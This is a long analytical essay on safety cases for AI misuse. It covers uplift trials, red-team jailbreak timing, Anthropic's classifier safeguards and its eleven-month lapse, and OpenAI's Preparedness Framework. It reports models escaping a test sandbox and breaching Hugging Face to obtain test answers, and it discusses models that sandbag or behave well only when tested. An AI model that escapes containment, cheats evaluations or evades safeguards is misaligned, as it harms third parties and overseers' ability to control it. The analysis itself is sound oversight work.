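This result is weaker evidence against uplift than it looks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, but far fewer people succeeded in both groups. The trial therefore had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group also did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants.

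The researchers then combined all the tasks in a statistical model they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with a small reduction in the success rate, no effect, or more than a doubling.

In the invented example, the unguarded assistant multiplied expected successes by six, from 0.05 to 0.30 a year. If the trial's figure of 1.4 applied to whole attempts, the unguarded assistant would add 0.02 successes a year, or two expected deaths. Even at 2.62, it would add about eight deaths, below the limit of 15, so the developer could argue that it needed no safeguards.

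This trial does not support that argument. A real attempt has more stages than a single task, and a small advantage at each stage could add up. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, so a longer trial might have found a larger difference in final success. The uplift model needs a curve that extends over months, but the trial covered about 156 hours of work. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

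Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The models date from mid-2025, and participants had only four hours of training in how to use them. Many struggled to get accurate answers, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who learn to use newer models well might get much more help.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a larger effect on written work. People without a scientific background wrote plans for a virology experiment, and those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The results of the two studies may differ because the models are better at explaining a procedure than at helping somebody carry it out. If so, a developer that took its success curves from written tests would overestimate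 the danger. That is safer than underestimating it, but could lead the developer to impose safeguards that are little needed.

The evidence conflicts on whether heavier AI use is linked to success in practical work. The institute reports from internal studies that novices who used AI more were more likely to succeed, but Hong and colleagues found no clear relationship on the task they examined. Neither comparison is randomized, because people choose how much to use a model. The institute also gives few details of its studies.

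### How long real safeguards last

The institute's red team has measured how long it takes to evade safeguards on real systems. The trends report covers two years of testing and is dated 18 December 2025 in the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The team found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems provided forbidden information almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards.

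Finding a universal jailbreak now takes longer in the best-defended systems. For two models released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to find one for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than 7 hours in the later model. The first jailbreak was already public, whereas the expert had to develop the second. The AI Security Institute expects that a novice would take far longer.

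Seven hours is a forty-fold improvement, but it is short compared with a 20-week attempt. If a novice could buy or copy an expert's jailbreak and it kept working, the safeguards would add almost nothing to the length of the attempt. They would delay the attacker much more if the developer found and repaired each jailbreak within a day, because the attacker would need a new one every time. The protection in the example safety case therefore depends heavily on detection, repairs and bans. The institute published the time to a first jailbreak, which is weak evidence of how well those measures work.

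Progress has also been uneven. The institute found that basic, widely known jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, and that safeguards were usually much weaker outside biology. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack, so safeguard strength seems to depend mostly on the developer's effort. In 2026 the red team took about six hours to get hacking advice from a new ChatGPT model, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report that appeared in The Indian Express. The institute also announced in February 2026 that it had developed an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

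FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, has also compared developers under identical conditions. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports the results of attacking four leading models with combinations of publicly documented techniques. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for two of the models at a cost of less than $300 each. It found none for the other two, and takes this to mean that finding one by this method would cost more than $14,200.

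That is a good result for the two stronger models, but FAR.AI presents its standard as a minimum. Clymer and colleagues assume a novice with up to $30,000, so a search that stops at $14,200 doesn't cover everything the novice could afford. The search also leaves out methods that are not yet public, including any the best human attackers would invent.

The gap between developers also affects the uplift model, because an attacker whom one assistant refuses can go to another. Clymer and colleagues define the baseline as a world in which the assistant is not deployed, but don't say which rival assistants exist in that world. Suppose a poorly guarded rival already gives novices a 1% chance of success in 4 weeks and 5% in 20 weeks. The baseline is then 0.30 expected successes a year, and the developer could release an equally capable assistant with no safeguards and report zero uplift. If two developers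 each used the other's product as the baseline, both could pass, even though together they had raised expected successes from 0.05 to 0.30 a year. A safety case should therefore report uplift against both a world with no such assistants and the world as it is.

Comparisons between developers would be easier if they all measured safeguards in the same way. A result in expert hours, for example, can't be compared directly with one in dollars. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, concludes that there is no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards are effective or to compare them across models.

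The safety case doesn't apply to models that anyone can download, because their users can remove the safeguards. A developer could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, as Feakins and colleagues recommend. The institute tested this on models of proteins in October 2026 and found that it was effective, but that further training might undo it.

### A limit on risk with nothing about benefit

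C0 compares the added risk with T and does not account for the assistant's benefits. The FDA tolerates more risk for more serious diseases, but under C0 the same limit would apply to an assistant that speeds up vaccine research and one that writes advertisements. Benefits could influence the choice of T, but Clymer and colleagues suggest only that the developer translate the risk levels in its own safety framework into numbers.

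The paper mentions that a developer could argue that its model makes society more resilient, for instance by helping to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. In the uplift model, this would reduce either the damage from a successful attack or the chance of success. The uplift model would count a benefit only if it reduced the same harm that the assistant might cause, so a cure for an unrelated disease would not affect the result.

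The safety case also omits the burden that the safeguards place on ordinary users. An assistant that refused every question about biology would do very well in the red-team test, and nothing in the tree would count against it. The false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic would show this burden. The developer should also explain why it set T at 15 expected deaths a year rather than 5, since most of the people who might die would have had no part in that choice.

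## Anthropic's reports on its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse

Anthropic had to make an argument similar to the one in the AI Security Institute's hypothetical example, but about a real product. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, which it thought might help someone make a biological weapon, and published its reasons for considering the safeguards good enough. Readers can use Anthropic's later reports to compare that argument with what happened next. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its main safeguard had been off for one large group of users for eleven months.

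### The claim in May 2025

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorts models by AI Safety Level (ASL). Under the 2025 policy, a model needed ASL-3 protections once it could significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could give that much help, but added the protections as a precaution because it could not rule this out.

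The policy required safeguards that make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a redacted version of an internal document, Anthropic interpreted this to mean that it must identify the most likely paths by which AI could help individuals with such weapons and put significant obstacles in those paths. It considered stricter readings, which would have required it to guard against unlikely paths as well or to stop every attempt on the likely ones, but rejected them as disproportionate. It set no numerical limit like Clymer and colleagues' T because it thought nobody could base such an estimate on real-world statistics.

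That reason is fair, but the resulting claim is easier to satisfy than a limit on harm, because a developer can put a significant obstacle in an attacker's way and still leave more risk than the public would accept.

The threat model describes someone without specialist training who needs answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. Refusal training alone would not stop this person, because universal jailbreaks for most models were easy to find. Anthropic therefore focused on making *highly effective* universal jailbreaks rare, meaning those that work across the whole subject and largely preserve the quality of the answers. It consulted specialists, including the consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, but keeps the details secret. Outsiders therefore can't check whether attackers need weeks of help, an assumption on which most of the argument depends.

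### The safeguards, then and nine months later

The table compares the safeguards listed in May 2025 with their position in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published that February.

| Safeguard | Evidence or plan in May 2025 | Position in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that screen requests and replies as they happen | Human and automated attacks, described below | Anthropic has changed them repeatedly to make them more robust and cheaper. |
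| Offline monitoring, in which slower classifiers search past conversations for jailbreaks | No test results | Anthropic gives it less priority because the findings were not actionable enough. |
| Vetting of customers who may use a model without the classifiers | Manual review of each customer | One life-sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions. A few hundred other users have them, as do government users with US security clearances. |
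| Bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks | $1,500 to $26,000 per report | The maximum is $45,000, and more than 100 people take part in an average month. |
| Contractors who watch public forums and black markets | No results yet | They have found no universal jailbreak. |
| Rapid response to new jailbreaks | Under an hour to train a new classifier and 1 to 2 hours to test it, but possibly days to install it | Repairs took longer than Anthropic had hoped. |

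In 2025 Anthropic counted offline monitoring towards two of the policy's requirements, defence in depth and continued monitoring. Offline monitoring was also the only safeguard in the table designed to catch ordinary users who got past the classifiers. Without it, Anthropic depends more on bounty hunters and contractors to learn about jailbreaks that people keep secret.

### Thousands of hours of attempts

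The classifiers are language models that Anthropic trained on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the research behind them, counted a tester's result as a success if the reply covered enough of the topics listed for that question.

For the first large test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version. Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours on it. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that made the model answer most of the questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would.

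Anthropic then ran a public challenge with classifiers trained to block questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past them on the first of eight questions, four got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50.

Even successful jailbreaks seemed to make the model less useful. Anthropic counted the expected details in each reply that passed. Its average scores for the eight questions add up to 38.7 for the testers and 55.95 for a model without safeguards, so the testers' replies contained about 70% as much of this detail. Anthropic points out that a patient attacker might get more, because testers moved on as soon as they passed. The company describes the unguarded model's scores as consistently much higher, although on one question they were lower (4.4 against 4.8).

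Neither test used the system that Anthropic released. The classifiers for Opus 4 were smaller and tuned to block fewer legitimate requests, and either change could make them easier to defeat. At first they covered only biological weapons, so the chemical questions in the public challenge were a substitute for biological ones.

Anthropic used automated tests to connect the old results to the new system. On a saved set of attacks that had drawn detailed answers from an early version, the classifiers that withstood thousands of hours of testing blocked 93.1%, and the new ones blocked 98.3%. The new classifiers also blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 examples made by applying known jailbreak methods to 25 harmful biology questions. These results are good evidence about known attacks, but stored attacks can't adapt as a person would, by abandoning whatever the new classifiers blocked and building on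 whatever they missed. Because the 10,000 examples came from only 25 questions, they are also much weaker evidence than 10,000 different questions would be.

Anthropic came closer to measuring harm in a small trial where it asked 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no experience in biology to write a plan for obtaining a virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a guarded model with a jailbreak developed by an expert. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group, even though it had an extra day. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both, which suggests that the jailbreak degraded the model's answers enough to remove most of their value. With eight people per group, however, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks would degrade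 answers as much.

More outsiders have tested the later versions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) reports that bounty hunters, the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and FAR.AI attacked various versions of the system.

### What no successes among the testers can show

The rule of three from the aficamten trial also gives an upper limit for the first test, in which nobody succeeded. If all 405 people Anthropic invited made a serious attempt, the chance of success per tester could be as high as 0.7% (3 divided by 405). If only 183 did, it could be as high as 1.6%.

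These limits apply to real attackers only if those attackers resemble the testers. The 3,000 hours average about 7 hours each across 405 people, or 16 hours each across 183. Nobody in the public challenge answered all eight questions in less than 33 hours, so many people in the first test may have stopped too soon. An attacker working for months has more time and a stronger motive, and may need answers to questions that the classifiers guard less well.

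The chance that at least one person succeeds also grows with the number of people who try. The next table assumes that their attempts succeed or fail independently.

| People who make a serious attempt | Chance of at least one success, if each has a 1.6% chance | Chance of at least one success, if each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 1% |
| 50 | 55% | 5% |
| 200 | 96% | 18% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

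This assumption fails once somebody publishes a method, as it does for attacks on infusion pumps. Anyone who copies a universal jailbreak has a chance of success far above 1.6%. From then on, the danger depends mainly on how long the jailbreak keeps working, so Anthropic expresses the remaining risk in days.

### The words in which Anthropic accepts the remaining risk

Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be "available for 1 day out of 5–10, or less", which is at most about 36 to 73 days a year. It considered this acceptable because such jailbreaks would probably make the model's answers worse, and because it expected to notice if they became more common and then consider more burdensome remedies.

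Anthropic did not calculate this forecast from its test results, and the forecast does not specify whether the days would be scattered or consecutive. Someone who needed to come back with new questions every week would be interrupted repeatedly if a jailbreak worked on 36 scattered days in the year, but would get five weeks of continuous help if it worked for 36 days in a row. The forecast allows either case, although the reason for accepting it applies only to the first. A limit on how many days in a row a jailbreak could work would have been more informative.

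The forecast also covers only one kind of attacker. Anthropic's main analysis left out people who need only a short period of help. Anthropic believed they were less likely to succeed, but said it was "not in a position to have a confident view". It accepted a lower level of protection against them and against anyone using an approach to such weapons that it had not studied. In the same month, Anthropic amended its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to protect the model from theft by any sophisticated insiders. Previously, the policy had excluded only those working for a state.

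In the safeguards report, Anthropic then considers six other ways an attacker could get prolonged help and judges each one unlikely. The attacker might find a private jailbreak, buy one, exploit a customer's exemption, steal the model, use a copy someone else had stolen, or learn enough from innocent-looking questions. Anthropic gives reasons for each judgement but no probabilities, and it does not combine the six risks. If each route had, hypothetically, an independent 5% chance of working in a given year, the chance that at least one worked would be 26%. Goemans and colleagues want a safety case to address this combined risk separately.

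If an important assumption fails, the Responsible Scaling Officer must investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. Anthropic describes its list of possible actions as examples, not commitments, so a reader can't tell which failure would make it withdraw the model.

### The cost in wrongly refused requests

In 2025 Anthropic said it had greatly reduced false alarms between the research stage and the released system, but it published no rate for ordinary traffic. In one experiment, the company retrained a classifier on variations of jailbreaks from the first half of a set of attacks, then tested it on the second half. The attackers' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false alarms on graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Biologists routinely ask such questions, but ordinary users rarely do, so the false-alarm rate for ordinary users would be much lower.

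When the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, flag a request about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, they can pass it to a less capable model. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions and sometimes affects legitimate requests. The figure combines correct and mistaken flags across all three subjects, so it doesn't show how many biologists have legitimate requests redirected.

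Anthropic gives an example of the research at stake. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A classifier that blocked every question about venom toxins could hinder the development of similar drugs.

### The first Risk Report and its baseline

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Under version 3, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its models, including those it uses only internally, and now includes the content of the earlier safeguards report. The policy also recommends an industry-wide standard under which a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using its products or stealing its models. This standard is closer to a limit on harm than the earlier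 "significant obstacles" standard, and Anthropic concluded that it met the new one.

Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". Since May 2025 it had learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak, which was better than its forecast. Bounty hunters and other testers had found private ones, and Anthropic had fixed all but the latest. But it gave no repair times, so readers can't check those times against a deadline such as the one month in the AI Security Institute's example. Its contractors found nothing on the black market, but Anthropic conceded that this may be because they failed to get into the places where people sell jailbreaks.

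The rating also lacks a measurement of the first term in the residual-risk sum, the risk without safeguards. In a trial with Opus 4, people who used the unguarded model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63%, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. Anthropic did not repeat the trial with Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time of the report, because it reserves these expensive trials for weaker models that might not need ASL-3 safeguards. That is a sensible way to decide which models need protection, but it doesn't show how much risk the safeguards on Opus 4.6 have to reduce.

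The choice of baseline determines how competitors' models affect Anthropic's assessment of risk. In 2025 Anthropic compared its models with the tools available to attackers in 2023. Its Risk Report instead gives two risks. The marginal risk is what Anthropic's models add to the risk from other developers' models, and the absolute risk is what the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. Using absolute risk avoids the problem of developers treating each other's products as the baseline. Anthropic gave both risks the same rating.

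Anthropic also considers benefits, but those of the company's work as a whole. It believes this work passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because it keeps the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things, such as informing the world about AI and making safer practices practical. This argument depends largely on what the industry would be like without Anthropic at the frontier. Nobody can test that, whereas a trial can measure the benefits to patients that the FDA weighs when it reviews a drug.

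### Eleven months without the classifiers

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the most serious disclosure about biological weapons in Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block bioweapon-related content did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Anthropic's models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often with checks too weak to stop even the unskilled attackers in Anthropic's threat model. The setting that switched off blocking also switched off the records that would have revealed the problem.

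In a footnote to the 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic said it would treat a failure of the classifiers as somewhat worse than the release of a universal jailbreak, and that it expected such failures to be rare. For the contractors, the failure had existed since the safeguards were introduced. The February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has now corrected that report's rating from "very low" to "low".

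Red teaming would not have found this fault, because the testers attacked the classifiers only where they were running. The Nimrod safety case contained a similar error, since it relied on fire suppression in a compartment where the aircraft had none. Finding either error required checking that the safeguard was present everywhere the document relied on it.

Afterwards Anthropic had one of its models search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-team conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This makes it less likely that serious harm occurred, but the model may have missed some misuse. Reading a random sample of the conversations it did not flag would help to estimate how much.

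Anthropic concludes from the episode that it is now more likely to have similar problems it doesn't know about. In a safety case, the discovery weakens every claim that depends on a safeguard being switched on. The Next Web also reports a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors gained access to models outside their assigned work, including the highly capable Mythos Preview, which ran without biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and closed it off within 90 minutes.

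### CB-1, CB-2 and the outside reviewers

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. CB-2 concerns novel weapons and more capable attackers. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessments, reports that Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, but Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible" because of its safeguards.

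Anthropic still argues that its models lack the ability described by the CB-2 threshold, but it has changed the definition. The threshold used to cover AI that can "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its models may provide significant uplift to those attackers but don't meet the new threshold. That admission would have made it hard to argue that the models didn't meet the old one.

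The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), accepts substitution for experts as a reasonable main scenario, but worries that Anthropic will now look only at that one. He also thinks a company should need much stronger reasons to loosen a rule when it is about to cross it, since thresholds are set in advance to resist rationalisation. Leveson preferred fixed processes to safety cases for a similar reason. Mowshowitz agrees that a developer needs some freedom to correct a badly worded threshold. A developer could keep that freedom by reporting the result under both the old and new wordings for a year or so.

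The group MCNAIR examined the judgement for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Mythos 5.1 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.1, which has additional safeguards and is available for general use. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 abilities, so MCNAIR concentrates on whether the model can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. The newest automated CB-2 test the group knows of dates from May. It wants Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run more trials with people, and have independent assessors judge the risk. Anthropic had acknowledged part of the problem in February, when it described its CB-2 tests as unfinished and hard to relate to real attacks.

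The most thorough outside review concerns a different risk, automated research and development. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to unpublished material when it examined the February report's section on this risk, which Anthropic had rated very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concludes that the report does not adequately support this rating, and criticises the rigour of the analysis. The rating may still be right, and METR's findings don't carry over to biology, but they show that a reviewer with inside information can judge an argument inadequate when the company considered it sufficient.

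Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can demand an outside review of the Risk Reports, did not request one in August. Anthropic instead gave its own Mythos 5 model access to internal records and published the model's criticisms of a draft. One was that a section was more reassuring than the records supported. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said some would have been worth addressing in greater detail with more time. The review, which disclosed the model's conflict of interest, is useful for catching omissions but can't replace an independent one. Mowshowitz thinks the trust should request an outside review next time. He also gives Anthropic credit for revealing failures it could have kept quiet.

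### Biological misuse found after release

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the nearest equivalent to post-market surveillance. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could support either medicine or weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

In the first case, the classifiers blocked requests for help with a grant application about making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. The researchers used Claude through a reseller's platform, which then sent the blocked requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. In the second case, a researcher working on bird flu spent weeks using two of Anthropic's weakest models because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked the work. Anthropic estimates that the weak models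 gave only limited help.

Both cases are examples of displacement, as when OxyContin users switched to heroin. In the first case, the effect on the danger depends on how much the competitor's model helped, which Anthropic can't observe. In the second, displacement probably reduced the danger because the alternative was much less capable.

The classifiers did not block the third case, in which Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. They let through most of the work in the other two, which involved venoms and toxins. Anthropic says this was by design, because it built the classifiers to keep novices from recreating known weapons. These users were trained scientists, several of them in state-supported programmes, so they fall outside the 2025 threat model. The third case shows that a skilled user can get substantial help quickly, although drafting a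 grant application is far short of making a weapon.

The five cases don't show how common misuse is, because Anthropic chose them as notable examples. A more systematic search of 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Neither figure includes users Anthropic failed to identify.

Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably recognise a user's intentions in advanced biology, and therefore can't allow all the beneficial work while preventing all the harmful work. It now believes that the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities is to restrict them to vetted users. This would resemble a REMS, under which only certified doctors can prescribe a drug. It would also make safety depend more on vetting, which many vendors on the contractor platforms had done badly.

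## OpenAI's safeguards reports and its safety cases for training

Anthropic now thinks only vetted users should get its models' most advanced biological abilities. OpenAI applied a similar idea to hacking in September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra but limited the model's strongest cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI also has to guard against its own models, some of which escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into another company's systems.

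### High, Critical and "sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's safety framework. It covers abilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in AI research, where a model might speed up the development of its own successors. OpenAI uses it only for severe harm, meaning that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. In each area, a model can reach one of two levels:

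| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The model makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous. | The model creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no precedent. |
| Example from cybersecurity | It automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. | It finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. |
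| When safeguards must be ready | Before release, with security controls during development | During development as well as before release |
| Standard for the safeguards | The framework gives examples of safeguards and of ways to test them. | The framework has none, and tells OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified one. |

OpenAI may release a High model only if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it attaches no number or required degree of confidence to this phrase. The blog AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that without a stated level of assurance the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair, because it is hard to think of an event, short of a disaster, that would show that OpenAI had not sufficiently minimised a risk. By contrast, Anthropic forecast that public jailbreaks would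 work on at most one day in five, and readers could later see whether it was right.

Before release, OpenAI staff compile a Safeguards Report. They must list the ways severe harm could come about, match each one with safeguards, describe how well those safeguards work, assess the residual risk, and note any important limitations. Against human attackers, they can argue that attackers won't get the dangerous help, that monitoring will catch those who do before they cause too much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. They need at least one of these arguments for every plausible known route to harm. Because this requirement covers only known routes, a full safety case would also need an argument that the list of routes is complete.

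In the 2025 framework, OpenAI also abandoned its earlier practice of rerunning capability tests on the model with its safeguards on, an approach it now calls flawed. A model that refuses plain test questions would look harmless even if a simple jailbreak could defeat its safeguards.

### Who accepts the risk, and what a rival can change

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reads the Safeguards Report and recommends whether to release the model. The chief executive or a delegate then decides and accepts any residual risk. This gives the model a clear risk owner, which the Nimrod's open hazards lacked. But the chief executive or delegate also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and can decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it.

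Outsiders see less than the committee does. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to publishing findings with each frontier model, but allows it to redact or summarise what it discloses about safeguards.

The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

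Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of harmful attempts and a rival's equally capable model stops 50%. Most attackers would use the rival's model, so OpenAI could argue that lowering its figure to 60% would add little harm. If the rival then improved to 95%, OpenAI would have to strengthen its safeguards again to stay more protective, but the clause sets no deadline, and attackers could use OpenAI's model in the meantime. Even when OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause, the committee considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, so competitors can still affect the decision. The UK AI Security Institute's example had the same problem with its uplift baseline.

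### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both without their usual guardrails. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that the models cheated by escaping from OpenAI's isolated environment and breaking into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and content, including the answers to the test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared this to an aircraft that crashes during a test flight and hits people who were not passengers.

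The public never had access to these versions of the models, so a safety case covering only release would have missed the danger. The framework called for safeguards against a misbehaving model before OpenAI used a model with High cyber abilities internally on a large scale. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had not covered all training and testing in which models could use tools. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest.

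OpenAI later concluded from tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If that is right, the fault resembles the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms, in that the company had a working safeguard but it was off where the danger arose.

After the incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and learns from a score, which can teach it to cheat if cheating scores well. OpenAI also put stronger barriers between its research systems and the internet, and extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. Automated monitors now look for signs of trouble and alert staff, who are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false.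 OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes the main evidence for the new monitoring. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This shows that the monitors would have caught that attack, but OpenAI designed them after studying it. The recorded activity also couldn't change in response to the monitors, just as Anthropic's stored jailbreaks couldn't adapt to a new classifier.

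On 20 September, a model in training used a network configuration error to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Containment failed but monitoring worked, which is some evidence that the two layers don't always fail together. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has also built a control that can stop a model's output in its research systems within 35 seconds of an order.

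Eighteen minutes would have been more than enough in July, when the models needed more than a day to reach their target. A more capable model may need much less time. For each new model, a safety case should therefore compare the response time with a revised estimate of how quickly that model could do serious damage.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model that had played no part in the July attack. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed the Critical rating, its first. It released Astra two days later.

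The evidence for the rating was strong. Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks that exploit known software flaws. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that researchers had disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than Sol on this test, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

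The framework's next requirement is less clear. Under the framework, OpenAI had to halt development until it had specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but it had expected to update the framework before any model reached that point. OpenAI instead paused part of the work, continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls and restarted its largest run on 28 August. It may regard its August requirements as the missing standard, but its posts mostly describe measures rather than the criteria those measures must meet, so outsiders have little to check Astra against.

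A new framework might settle this. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its 2025 framework, but no new version seems to have appeared by the start of December. OpenAI published a separate governance framework for the EU and California rules in May, but it was still based on the 2025 framework.

OpenAI's case for release relied partly on restricting access. Only a small group of testers would get Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions at first, followed by defenders in the Daybreak Blue programme. The model refuses requests to use them from everyone else, and classifiers and account checks provide further protection. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol.

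That cuts the misses from 41% to 8.5%, but an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. The classifiers may catch many of the attempts that get past the model. A reader would need the classifiers' miss rate on those attempts to estimate the residual risk, but OpenAI did not include it in the announcement. It left further details of the safeguard tests to the system card, the technical report that accompanies a model.

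On 1 September OpenAI stated its belief that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, but in the same post it said that a new wave of red teaming was still in progress. Two days later, it reported that new rounds had confirmed the improvements. The results may well have been good, but a company that has announced its conclusion has a reason to interpret late results favourably. Leveson's criticism of safety cases applies here, and OpenAI could have avoided it by waiting two days to announce its judgement.

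According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that the safeguards may stop ordinary users' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. ChatGPT may prompt users to review a flagged action before the model continues. Users who see many false alarms may start approving everything, just as hospital staff learn to ignore frequent alerts, so OpenAI should measure how often users approve harmful actions.

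### When the opponent is the model

The framework lists five claims that OpenAI can use to argue that a model won't cause severe harm by itself. The last column of the table adds a way a deceptive model could make the evidence misleading.

| Claim | Evidence that the framework suggests | How the evidence could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't carry out such harm alone. | Tests of long tasks without human direction | The model does badly on purpose. |
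| It has good values. | Red-team scenarios and records of past use | It behaves well when it suspects a test. |
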